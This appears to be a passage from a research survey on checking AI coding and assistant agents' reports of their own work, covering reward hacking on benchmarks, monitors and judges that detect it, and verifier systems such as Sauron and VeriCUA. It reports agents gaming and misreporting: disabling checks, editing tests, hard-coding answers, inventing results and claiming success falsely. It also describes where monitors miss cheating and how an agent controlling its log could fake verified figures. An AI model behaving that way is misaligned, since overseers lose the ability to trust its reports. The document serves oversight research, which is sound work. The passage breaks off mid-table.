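CAISI found that on five of 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests with code that clearly didn't fix the problem. In one task, an internal check failed when certain keys and values overlapped. The bug report suggested removing the duplicates, but o4-mini disabled the check. CAISI found no such cases for the other four models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

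All five models edited test code at least once, and o4-mini did so in eight instances. None of these edits worked, because the grader restores the original tests before it scores a patch. A verifier that relied on the agent's own log would not have had this protection.

Several models found loopholes in some graders. One cybersecurity benchmark asked agents to exploit a specific software flaw, but its grader checked only whether the target server showed a certain effect. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced that effect by other means. The tests and the passes were genuine, but a pass didn't show that an agent could exploit the flaw.

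These figures come from a few models, all now more than a year old, on a few benchmarks, but they show why occasional manual checks are inadequate. If 1% of runs contain successful cheating, about the rate for o4-mini, a random sample of 20 runs will miss it 82% of the time. NIST also warns that spot-checking may miss infrequent cheating.

### What a passed self-check is worth

An honest check can still miss an error, and this is probably the more common problem. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran ten agents three times on each of 89 command-line tasks, which produced 2,669 usable runs.

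Three language models found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and classified the result of the agent's next check. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official grader, so they could compare the agent's conclusion with the ground truth at the same moment.

Luo and colleagues found that agents checked their work in 99.53% of the runs that reached a complete solution, although the surrounding software never prompted them to. The checks included running tests, trying the program on an input, compiling it, querying a service and looking at a file. The figure includes even narrow checks, such as confirming that a file exists, and the researchers didn't report how often agents used each kind.

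| Agent | First solutions that were right | Right solutions that passed the self-check | Wrong solutions that the self-check caught | Passed solutions that were right | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 93% | 70% | 30% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 92% | 50% | 64% | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49% | 90% | 58% | 67% | 2.1 |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 90% | 61% | 52% | 2.3 |

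(The likelihood ratios follow from the published rates if one ignores the few checks that gave no usable result.)

On average, a passed self-check roughly doubled the odds that the solution was right, which made it about as informative as a success report from the customer-service agents that often reported falsely. A failed self-check was much more informative, since 93% of the solutions that failed one were wrong.

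GPT-5.5's reported passes were more reliable than Qwen3.5-9B's only because its first solutions were right more often. Its checks caught a smaller share of its own errors, perhaps because a stronger agent's remaining errors are harder to find. If a verifier starts from the 49% rate at which GPT-5.5's first solutions are right, a reported pass should therefore raise the estimated chance that the solution is right only to 64%.

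These figures apply to an agent's first complete solution, but a verifier normally reviews the last one. Between the two, the agents repaired about half of the errors they had detected, and average accuracy rose from 32% to 57%. The study didn't measure how well the final check predicts success. The models' classifications of the checks matched human-reviewed labels on 77% to 87% of a small sample.

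Luo and colleagues also trained three smaller agents to check their own work better. After a smaller model produced a solution, a stronger model took over to test and repair it, and the smaller model learned from these continuations. The smaller models' success rates rose by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training on the stronger model's complete runs helped less. Both methods train the agent under review, so they don't teach a separate verifier how much to trust the agent's report that its tests passed.

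### Planted defects that two verifiers missed

A verifier could in principle compensate for weak checks by examining the logs closely. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests whether models notice when a log doesn't support the conclusion.

In one system, agents configure the routers of a computer network, and trusted software then collects each router's output into a dossier. Fixed rules check the dossier's sources, dates and contents, and a verifier model decides whether the evidence shows that the job is complete.

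The researchers took six dossiers from successful tasks and made four altered versions of each. Every altered version had one visible defect:

- a snapshot of the network that was out of date
- output attributed to a command that wasn't among the declared ones
- an observation that a later observation contradicted
- a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device

The fixed rules didn't cover these four defects, so all 24 altered dossiers reached the verifiers. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark each assessed every dossier three times, in random order and without labels. Both accepted every dossier, clean or altered, all three times. A separate rule-based checker accepted all six clean dossiers and rejected all 24 altered ones, but the researchers had written it specifically to detect these defects.

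The 24 altered dossiers came from only six tasks, so the sample is effectively smaller than 24. If all 24 were independent, a verifier that accepts fewer than 88% of such dossiers would have less than a 5% chance of accepting them all. With six independent cases, that threshold falls to 61%. Repeating each assessment showed that the models were consistent but did not add cases. Both models were also small or fast versions, so a stronger verifier might do better.

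The networks in this experiment were working, so the verifiers didn't approve any wrong work. But they failed to notice that the evidence no longer supported the conclusion, even though the conclusion was true. A companion test shows how this failure can lead to a false acceptance. Zhang and colleagues broke the network but kept the observations from before the fault. A checker that used only the content of the observations accepted all nine of these dossiers, while rules that tracked when each observation was collected rejected all nine.

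### Held-out tests and model judges

Model judges appear to do better on code. In *EvilGenie*, agents attempted 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that contained most of the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers hid the remaining tests. To detect reward hacking, they ran the hidden tests, checked whether the agent had edited or deleted the test files, and asked a model to judge the final code given the problem statement.

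The held-out tests flagged some honest mistakes and missed some shortcuts. Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, three were partial shortcuts and four were honest mistakes, such as a correct method that ran too slowly. Three other shortcuts by Claude Code passed all the visible and held-out tests. Some hard-coded submissions failed the visible tests, so comparing visible and held-out results could not have flagged them.

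The table shows the judges' errors on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code. Nine of the problems had ambiguous tests, which either rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement.

| Judge | Hacks missed, clear problems | Honest work flagged, clear problems | Hacks missed, ambiguous problems | Honest work flagged, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
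| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Gabor and colleagues conclude that model judges are highly effective in clear cases and that held-out tests add little. The first conclusion is based on very few hacks. The paper reports 12 in total, although its breakdown by agent adds up to 11, and only four of those 11 were on clear problems. The best judges caught all four. People reviewed the submissions that at least one method had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so the table might omit hacks that every method missed.

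The authors acknowledge that the weakness of the held-out tests may also be specific to this benchmark. But even official test suites accept some wrong programs. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), OpenAI's Codex found 589 accepted but faulty programs among the 20,375 submissions it audited. Better held-out tests would catch more shortcuts, but they couldn't distinguish a shortcut from an honest mistake.

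Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine ambiguous problems, but on only one of the 145 clear ones. An honest solution often couldn't pass the tests for the ambiguous problems, so a developer who sees many hacks on one task should check whether its tests are fair.

### Telling cheating from honest failure

A judge can look good if it only has to distinguish cheating from correct work. Distinguishing cheating from honest work that failed is harder, because both can end with a score that is too high. Kezendirane (2026) built a task around this distinction in *Hacking or Just Failing?*.

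The agent must match customer orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of listed orders it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without doing the work. It can also score high honestly by attempting every order, even if it gets some wrong. To label a run, Kezendirane replayed it, undid the suspicious action and recalculated the score, taking a drop as evidence that the action had inflated it.

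An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B produced 14 runs with an attempted exploit and 35 honest failures. The monitors received the full record of each run and a list of the changes made at each step. One prompt named the two exploits, and the other defined manipulation as any action that raises the score without real progress, giving the two exploits as examples.

| Monitor | Prompt | Exploits caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) | AUROC |
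|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Names the exploits | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defines manipulation by its effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Names the exploits | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Defines manipulation by its effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Two fixed rules | None | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

(The AUROC compares exploits only with the 29 honest failures whose scores were too high.)

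Changing the prompt mostly made the Llama monitor more or less strict. Gemini separated the two groups better on identical inputs, with an AUROC of 0.80, although the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.93 with 14 exploits. The fixed rules did best, which isn't surprising because they use almost the same definitions as the labels.

Kezendirane then tried an exploit that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. An agent that has finished two of its four orders scores 50%. If it adds two easy orders from another batch and completes them, its score rises to 67% with no progress on the assigned work. The rules caught none of 25 such runs. Zhang and colleagues did not test their rule-based checker on this kind of unlisted exploit.

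Gemini didn't flag any of them either, even with the prompt that defined manipulation by its effect. It usually described the extra orders correctly but treated the run as merely incomplete. The smaller Llama monitor, given the full record without the list of changes, flagged all 25 exploit runs and none of the 25 honest failures. But its explanations were all wrong, because they said the agent had removed orders when it had added them. When the list of changes was included, the monitor also flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures. All 25 exploit runs followed one script, so the monitor may have achieved its perfect score by reacting to one kind of event, and it may not recognize new exploits.

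### Long runs and missing records

Two other studies tested judges on much longer and messier runs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces HackBench, a set of 169 runs by agents doing machine learning research. The hacks include inventing results, training on the test data and leaving bad results out of an average. The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but the median hack involves one command.

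In HackBench, a monitor has to identify exactly which commands in an agent's run make up a hack, so it can recognize that a run is dishonest and still lose points for choosing the wrong command. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, averaged 70% precision and 73% recall, with an F1 score (which combines the two) of 65. GPT-5.5 scored 51 and GLM-5.2 scored 32. Only 41 of the 169 runs contain hacks that agents produced unprompted. For the other 128, the researchers had a model insert a hack into another run and adjust the later outputs to match. Because every run contains a hack, HackBench can't measure how often a monitor would accuse an honest agent.

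*BenchShield* reports a far worse result. Zheng and colleagues gave a model the task, the agent's trajectory and the final outcome, and asked whether the run contained reward hacking. The model was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The paper describes a sample of 40 trajectories, but these error rates fit a sample of 40 hacked and 40 honest runs better.

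The researchers conclude that a trajectory alone doesn't contain enough information. For example, it may not show which files the grader read or where the final score came from. Missing information can't be the whole explanation, because a judge that guessed would be right about half the time on a balanced sample, and this one did worse. The difference may be due to chance in the sample, or the judge may have applied a different definition of cheating from the annotators'. Zheng and colleagues count a failed attempt as a violation even if it had no effect on the score, and they note that benchmarks differ on such cases.

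The full system reached 96% accuracy when it had records from the software that ran the evaluation. This figure excludes the 18 runs, out of 144, on which the system gave no verdict. If those count as failures, accuracy falls to 84%. The two trials also used different runs and different verdicts, so the gap between 36% and 96% doesn't isolate the effect of the additional records.

### Why the results differ

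| Study | What the judge received | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EvilGenie* | Problem and final code | 308 submissions, 4 hacks on clear problems | Best judges caught all 4 |
| *Hacking or Just Failing?* | Full record of a short run | 14 exploits and 35 honest failures | AUROC up to 0.84 for Gemini with the list of changes |
| HackBench | Full record of a long run | 169 hacks, no honest runs | Best F1 of 65 |
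| *BenchShield*, trajectory only | Task, trajectory and outcome | Hacks and honest runs with human labels | 36.4% accuracy |

Judge strength explains some differences within each study. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed all four clear hacks in *EvilGenie*, and Gemini did better than Llama on the same runs. But judge strength doesn't explain the differences between studies. Zheng and colleagues used Claude Opus 5, which also led on HackBench, for the model calls in their evaluation.

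The evidence available to the judge probably matters more. A hard-coded answer in a contest program appears in the submitted code, which may be only a page long. In HackBench, the evidence may be one command among hundreds, and recognizing it can require knowing how the research should have been done. But extra evidence helps only if the judge can use it. When Kezendirane added the list of changes to the full record, Gemini caught fewer exploits and Llama raised more false alarms.

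A judge's measured performance also depends on the cases used to test it. Most honest submissions in *EvilGenie* were ordinary attempts, while Kezendirane deliberately included failures that resembled cheating. Real work contains far fewer hacks than either Kezendirane's set or HackBench. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 runs contain a hack and that Gemini performs as it did with the effect-based prompt, catching 9 of every 14 hacks and flagging 1 of every 35 honest runs. It would catch about six hacks and wrongly flag about 28 honest runs, so fewer than one flag in five would be correct. A developer could use the flags to choose runs for closer inspection, but rejecting every flagged run would mean rejecting mostly honest work.

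## Checking claims against independent evidence

A verifier can use an agent's report without trusting it. The report suggests where to look, and only what the verifier finds there supports the verdict. This keeps the useful part of the agent's account, whereas the judges in *Gaming the Judge* rejected more good work when researchers removed the agent's reasoning. For the invoice patch, the steps would be:

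1. Extract the claims and requirements. The agent's summary claims that the program now applies discounts one after another and that all tests pass. The user's request supplies the requirements, which are correct totals and no change to anything else.
2. For each of these, find a source that the agent could not alter, such as a clean copy of the project or the original tests.
3. Read the source or rerun the test. Here the verifier applies the patch to the clean copy and computes the total for a $100 invoice with discounts of 10% and 30%.
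4. Compare the result with the claim. The total should be $63. If the program returns $90, the claim is false, however many of the agent's tests pass.
5. Record what remains unknown. If nobody tested refunds, the verdict should list them as unchecked.

The requirements have to come from the task because an agent that chooses where the verifier looks can point to the parts that work.

### How Sauron checks a claim

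Sanayei and colleagues built these steps into Sauron, a system of prompted models with no special training. It receives the user's request, the agent's final reply, the final state of the environment, the trajectory and a rubric of criteria for the task. A small model first groups criteria that probably need the same evidence. Four parts then do the checking:

- The investigator searches the final state and the trajectory with queries that return at most 24,000 characters each. When it finds something relevant, it proposes a claim and gives the exact location of the source.
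- The evidence verifier fetches that source itself and rejects the claim if the source doesn't exist. If the claim is exact, such as a stored value of $20,000, ordinary code makes the comparison.
- The faithfulness checker handles claims that need interpretation. It is a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't influence it.
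- The verdict finalizer accepts a proposed verdict only if the verified claims are enough to support it. To pass a criterion about "every" item, they have to cover every item.

In one case, a user asked an agent to track February spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replied only that it had updated the report. One of the 30 criteria required the Amazon total in the saved report to match the account data. The investigator found a total of $1,147 in the report, but the agent's account lookup in the trajectory had returned $1,832.48. The evidence verifier checks both figures at their sources, and the mismatch supports a verdict of "unmet".

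The same lookup helped determine whether the agent had consulted the user's Chase account before reporting the total. The final state doesn't show what the agent read or when.

### How well Sauron works

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs by a personal assistant based on Claude Opus 4.8. Human annotators had labeled 2,586 criteria as met or unmet. The table compares five verifiers that all used GPT-5.6 Sol. F1 measures how well each verifier found unmet criteria.

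| Verifier | What it could inspect besides the agent's reply | F1 | Disagreements with human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state and trajectory | 0.96 | 65 | $298 |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | 121 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | 124 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | 688 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trajectory | 0.52 | 1,204 | $235 |

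Autorubric's result shows that an agent's reply is weak evidence on its own. But access to other evidence isn't enough, because Agent-as-a-Judge had the same kinds of evidence as Sauron and still did worst of all.

Sauron outscored Gandalf partly because it received the trajectory and Gandalf didn't. On the 411 criteria about how the agent worked, Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. On criteria about the outcome, the scores were closer, at 0.96 and 0.93. Sauron cost about $3 per run. With the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna, the whole test cost $7.80 and Sauron's F1 was still 0.91.

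The researchers also made 637 matched pairs of faulty and clean runs for the kind of test described in the section on measurement. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. The next-best system, a version of Autorubric that received the whole trajectory, caught 84% and raised false alarms on 13%.

The largest gaps were on faults in which the trajectory and the final state disagreed. For one type, the researchers changed a stored value so that it no longer matched the agent's report. On these faults, Sauron's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate by 90 percentage points. Gandalf flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even when given the whole trajectory.

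The 97% probably overstates how well Sauron would find unexpected faults. Each test asked about a single criterion that targeted the injected fault, which roughly narrowed down what the verifier had to look for. Sauron did less well on TRAIL, a benchmark of 148 recorded runs in which people had marked the agents' real errors. It found 73% of the error locations in general assistant runs and 43% in coding runs, but identified both the location and the type of error for only 44% and 10%, respectively. It still beat both rivals, but cost about twice as much.

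### Which parts of Sauron matter

Sanayei and colleagues removed or changed one part at a time and tested each version on 860 decisions.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost relative to the full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trajectory | −0.15 | 1.00× |
| Whole trajectory given at once | +0.01 | 3.03× |
| No faithfulness checker | −0.03 | 0.66× |
| No checking of claims | −0.03 | 0.60× |
| A separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63× |

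Access to the trajectory mattered most, but this test exaggerates its value for ordinary work because about 40% of the decisions came from the fault pairs, and many of those faults were visible only in the trajectory. Checking the investigator's claims helped less, and all of that benefit came from the faithfulness checker. A developer with a tight budget could reasonably skip this check for low-stakes work, which would save about a third of the cost.

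The researchers reviewed all 65 disagreements with the human labels. In 48 of them, Sauron read a criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, it failed a report that gave a billing date as "May 22" because the criterion said May 22, 2026. It was too lenient in six cases, once accepting separate payments of $1,470 and $570 where the criterion required a stated total of $2,040. Only three disagreements were about what the evidence showed, and more evidence wouldn't settle the rest because they were about what the criterion meant.

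### What other verifiers may inspect

Three other projects let verifiers gather evidence, but differ in what the verifier can read and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

| Verifier | What it may inspect | If the evidence is inconclusive | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | Final state, files and trajectory | Counts the criterion as unmet and marks the evidence as missing | About $3 per run with GPT-5.6 Sol |
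| VeriCUA on a live machine | Files, databases, settings and the current screen | Abstains | About 39,000 tokens and 97 seconds per run |
| VeriCUA on a recording | Saved screens, the action log and text descriptions of the interface | Uses a judgment it made before exploring | 150,000 to 378,000 tokens per run |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier | Trajectory and delivered files, which it can run | Reports the work as unverified or only partly verified | Tens of minutes per run |
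| AJ-Bench judges | An environment rebuilt from the agent's actions, or the web | Must still pass or fail the work | Substantially more than a judge without tools |

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) checks agents that operate phones and computers. It calls evidence "attested" if it is an observation of the task's state, such as a file read, and "asserted" if it only records the agent's intentions or claims. Asserted evidence can guide the search, but it can't establish that a requirement is met. VeriCUA also needs refutations from two separate checks before it marks a requirement unmet, which protects correct work from a single misreading.

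The next table compares VeriCUA on live machines with a simpler method, in which a model writes one checking script per task. Both used Gemini 3 Flash without further training. VeriCUA's abstentions count as rejections in the acceptance figures.

| Environment | Right runs accepted: script | Right runs accepted: VeriCUA | Wrong runs accepted: script | Wrong runs accepted: VeriCUA | VeriCUA abstained |
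|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone) | 85% | 88% | 17% | 8% | 18% |
| OSWorld (desktop) | 78% | 71% | 26% | 14% | 22% |
| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 73% | 60% | 22% | 5% | 30% |

VeriCUA was stricter on OSWorld and ScienceBoard, but it was also better at telling successful runs from failed ones in all three environments. The published rates imply that d′, which measures this ability, rose from 2.0 to 2.6 on AndroidWorld, from 1.4 to 1.6 on OSWorld and from 1.4 to 1.9 on ScienceBoard. In one AndroidWorld run, the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. The script and a model that judged the final screen both accepted this. VeriCUA read the phone's media store and found the extra clips.

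Much of VeriCUA's improvement on AndroidWorld came from access to stored data. When it could inspect only the interface, it accepted 58% of correct runs. When it could also read files and databases, it accepted 88%, and it still accepted only three incorrect runs. Better evidence therefore reduced false rejections without increasing false acceptances, which a warning to be skeptical can't do.

The advantage is smaller on recordings, where the verifier cannot collect new evidence. VeriCUA correctly judged 87.2% of one set of human-labeled runs, while Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, correctly judged 89.7% of the same set with a single call per run.

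### Making the evidence decide the verdict

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits what its own models can decide. One prompted model derives the acceptance criteria from the task without seeing the agent's work or report, so the agent can't reduce the goal to something like "the provided tests pass". Other models propose, run and review the checks, and ordinary software turns the results into a verdict. The software withholds a pass if only the agent's recorded actions support the outcome.

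The researchers used the system to choose among five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. It ranked a passing attempt first on 30 of the 36 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts. A judge that used the same model but read only the trajectories did so on 24. Ties counted as successes if any of the tied attempts had passed, which may favor a system that sorts work into a few broad categories.

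Rerunning the work can also reveal faults that a benchmark misses. One task asked for a fast program that finds a matrix's largest eigenvalue and a matching eigenvector. The agent's program passed the official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the answer violated the task's condition. The agent's own stress test had reported a similar failure, but the agent submitted the program anyway.

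AJ-Bench (Shi et al.) tested prompted judges that had tools for reading files, querying databases and browsing the web, but no such rules. With tools, average F1 rose from 59 to 72 for GPT-5 mini and from 64 to 77 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But DeepSeek still accepted 49% of wrong runs on file tasks and 57% on database tasks.

Most of DeepSeek's mistakes on file tasks happened after it had used its tools. In 56% of them it misread what a tool returned, and in 37% it reasoned badly from correct evidence. One task required moving every file with duplicate content into a new folder. The judge found a copy of each duplicate still in the original folder and recognized that a strict reading of the task forbade this, but it called the agent's interpretation "defensible" and passed the run.

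### When the record itself is unreliable

In the house-fund case, Sauron read the $1,832.48 from the trajectory, not from the bank. The comparison works only if the agent could not edit the trajectory. If the agent controlled the recorder, it could replace $1,832.48 with $1,147. Sauron would then fetch the source, find an exact match and accept the false figure as verified.

As with test logs, developers can prevent this by keeping the recorder where the agent can't reach it. They can also let the verifier query the account itself, though the balance may have changed since the run. For each recorded event, Agent-as-a-Verifier stores a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if someone edits the event. A digest can reveal later tampering, but it can't show that the original entry was accurate or complete.

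A record can contain errors even if nobody has tampered with it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to use a particular version of a program and checked that it had, but the converted record showed the output of the previous command instead. Agent-as-a-Verifier, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, found no output with the version number and rejected correct work. GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model, did not treat the missing output as proof of a violation and confirmed the version from other events.

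An authentic record can also contain the agent's error. In another attempt at the same task, the agent ranked some documents incorrectly and submitted the wrong one. GPT-5.6 Luna verified the work because the submission matched the ranking the agent had computed. In a database recovery task, both models checked the result against a database that the agent itself had repaired. Comparing two things the agent produced shows only that they are consistent, so the verifier has to determine where the correct answer comes from.

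Rebuilding the environment doesn't fully solve this problem. For file, database and desktop tasks, AJ-Bench recreates the final state by replaying the agent's recorded actions, so a record with missing or altered actions could produce a state that never existed. If the original environment still exists, reading it through a separate account avoids that risk.

### Whether the reviewer is independent

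A verifier can have independent evidence and still interpret it with bias, for example when reviewing its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, none newer than GPT-5, by changing where an action appeared in a conversation. In the baseline version, a user presented the action in a new conversation and asked the model to rate it. In another version, the same action appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

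Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own turn. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code. In a simulation involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leaked document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently improve the results.

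The bias made models more lenient and also worse at telling right patches from wrong ones, because it raised the ratings of wrong patches more. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a new conversation, its AUROC for separating passing from failing patches was 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as an earlier turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when they appeared as its own turns.

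Merely telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect on its ratings. The average rating a model gave typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The reviewer therefore needs a fresh context that presents the work as material to examine, since deleting the agent's name from the prompt is not enough if the review takes place in the same conversation.

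Developers could easily miss this bias in testing. Khullar and colleagues found that it was usually weaker or absent when a model rated another model's actions, even if the conversation presented those actions as the rating model's own. A test set of stored examples from other agents would therefore make self-review look safer than it is. The researchers didn't study runs with many turns, so the size of the bias there is unknown.

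### What a different model adds

A fresh context removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the reviewer still has the same knowledge and blind spots. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of most wrong patches but 90% of those based on a misunderstanding it shares with the agent. If shared misunderstandings cause 30% of the wrong patches, its false acceptance rate is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

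A second copy of the verifier would repeat its verdicts on the shared misunderstandings, so requiring both copies to accept a patch would lower the rate only to about 28%, even if their other errors were independent. Adding a different model that accepts 10% of wrong patches of either kind would lower it to about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and real models from different companies share some errors because they learn from similar data.

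There is little direct evidence on this point. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, had Claude and Codex review each other's answers to 20 questions about a codebase. Eight reviews raised a point that a model judge considered important, but the sample was so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. The pilot didn't include reviews by a fresh copy of the same model, so it can't show that the benefit came from using a different company's model. Xu and Chen also cite a study by Song in which the two kinds of reviewer caught partly different planted errors.

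The strongest protection against errors shared by the agent and the verifier is evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. For example, both might add two discounts together when they should apply one after the other. A past invoice from the company's accounts that shows the right total would reveal the mistake.

### Where checking runs out

Some requirements, such as that a summary be concise or a design be easy to maintain, can't be checked against an independent source, and the effect of a change may not be known for months. A verifier can still check the factual parts of such work and leave the rest to a person, but it shouldn't present its opinion of the rest as a verified result.

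Other requirements can be checked in principle, but the verifier lacks the necessary evidence or equipment. VeriCUA had to fall back on its initial judgment for 23% of one set of web recordings. Agent-as-a-Verifier couldn't settle one image task because it couldn't run the required image model. A verifier may also receive only part of what it was supposed to read. In simulated tests, an earlier version of Xu and Chen's software recorded a clean verdict as a completed review even when only 1% of the input had reached the reviewer.

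When evidence is missing, a verifier gives more information by abstaining than by rejecting the work, because "unproven" and "wrong" call for different responses. A developer can send unproven work to a human reviewer or collect more evidence. Sauron's marker for missing evidence preserves this distinction, but a program that reads only the verdict would miss it.

Thorough checking can also take far longer than the work itself. Producing a Terminal-Bench attempt took about three minutes and cost about two cents, while Agent-as-a-Verifier took tens of minutes to check one. An agent that used the system while working solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took about ten times as long. The researchers didn't test whether the agent would have gained as much from spending the extra time on its own work.

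Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a costly mistake. If 30% of an agent's runs are wrong and a $3 check catches 85% of those without rejecting any good work, the check pays for itself only when accepting a wrong run costs more than about $12. Reviewing only the riskiest runs would be cheaper, but it requires identifying them in advance. Twelve of the 20 reviews in Xu and Chen's pilot found nothing important, and they have not yet reported whether a small model can predict which reviews to skip.

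## Training a verifier to weigh the agent's evidence

Before training a verifier, developers have to decide how it should treat what other agents tell it. Anthropic and OpenAI partly address this in their published descriptions of how they want their models to behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that when one copy of Claude delegates work to others, it should treat what they return as information, like a document or a search result, and not as an instruction. Anthropic wants Claude to judge such material by its source. Claude may trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism" toward unreliable websites. This resembles weighing evidence by its likelihood ratio, but without numerical values.

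Anthropic also allows Claude to treat another agent with suspicion once the agent is clearly adversarial. A verifier needs to be careful before then, because an agent can misreport its work without any sign of ill intent.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by who gave them, and gives tool outputs and quoted text no authority. If a comment in a patch tells reviewers to approve the patch, an OpenAI model should ignore the comment unless someone with authority has told it otherwise. But a log that ends in "12 passed" contains no instruction, so this rule doesn't cover whether a verifier should believe the log.

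Another rule in OpenAI's document is closer to the verifier's problem. Text with little authority shouldn't influence how a model interprets principles with more authority. By analogy, an agent's report shouldn't change what counts as finishing the user's task. Brown and colleagues' judge made a similar mistake when it adopted a doubtful reading of a file-sorting task after seeing a false note.

These documents describe intentions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect its document. Neither company specifies how much a given report should change a verifier's estimate, so a verifier would have to learn that from examples.

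### A training set of matched cases

The design in this part is a synthesis of ideas from the preceding sections, not a tested recipe. It applies the logic of the matched tests described earlier to training. Some cases combine one piece of work with several reports, and others combine one report with both right and wrong work. For the invoice bug, a small set might look like this:

| Patch | Agent's report | Label |
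|---|---|---|
| Drops the second discount | None | Wrong |
| Drops the second discount | "Fixed; all tests pass" | Wrong |
| Drops the second discount | "I could not get the second discount to apply" | Wrong |
| Applies both discounts | None | Right |
| Applies both discounts | "Fixed; all tests pass" | Right |
| Applies both discounts | "I have not checked refunds" | Right |

The labels come from ground truth, such as independent tests on a clean copy of the project. "Fixed; all tests pass" appears once with each label, so a verifier that reads only this report can do no better than give both patches a probability of 0.5. A verifier that uses each patch to compute the total for a $100 invoice with discounts of 10% and 30% can tell them apart, because only the working patch returns $63.

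The verifier states a probability $p_i$ that the work in case $i$ is right, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{(i,j)}(p_i - p_j)^2$$

The first term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. The second term penalizes the verifier for giving different estimates for two cases that have the same work but different reports. It covers $m$ such pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

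A proper scoring rule matters because some common training methods reward only the verdict. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a model write several judgments for each case, then trained judges on those that matched the ground-truth label. Their smaller judge scored 63% on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognize correct answers, compared with 23% for Qwen2.5-7B. This suggests that training on checked verdicts can greatly improve a judge. They also used a "margin" loss, which gives no further reward once the right verdict is sufficiently more probable than the wrong one. On its own, such a loss is lowest at the same stated probability whether the verifier's real belief is 0.6 or 0.9, so developers who want to accept work only above 0.8 couldn't rely on that probability to separate the two cases.

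### Why a large penalty discards useful information

The penalty seems attractive because it keeps confident wording from swaying the verifier, but a large penalty also removes the information in real agents' reports.

Take the customer-service agent from the table of likelihood ratios, which reports success on 98% of its right work and 47% of its wrong work and admits failure otherwise. If 70% of its work is right, it reports success 82.7% of the time. Suppose the verifier has no other evidence. Without a penalty, its best estimates are 0.83 after a success report and 0.08 after an admission, a gap of 0.75. If the first term of the loss covers the agent's ordinary reports and the second compares a success report with an admission for the same work, the best gap becomes

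$$0.75 \times \frac{k}{k + \lambda}, \qquad k = 0.827 \times 0.173 \approx 0.143$$

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Estimate after a success report | Estimate after an admission | Average Brier score |
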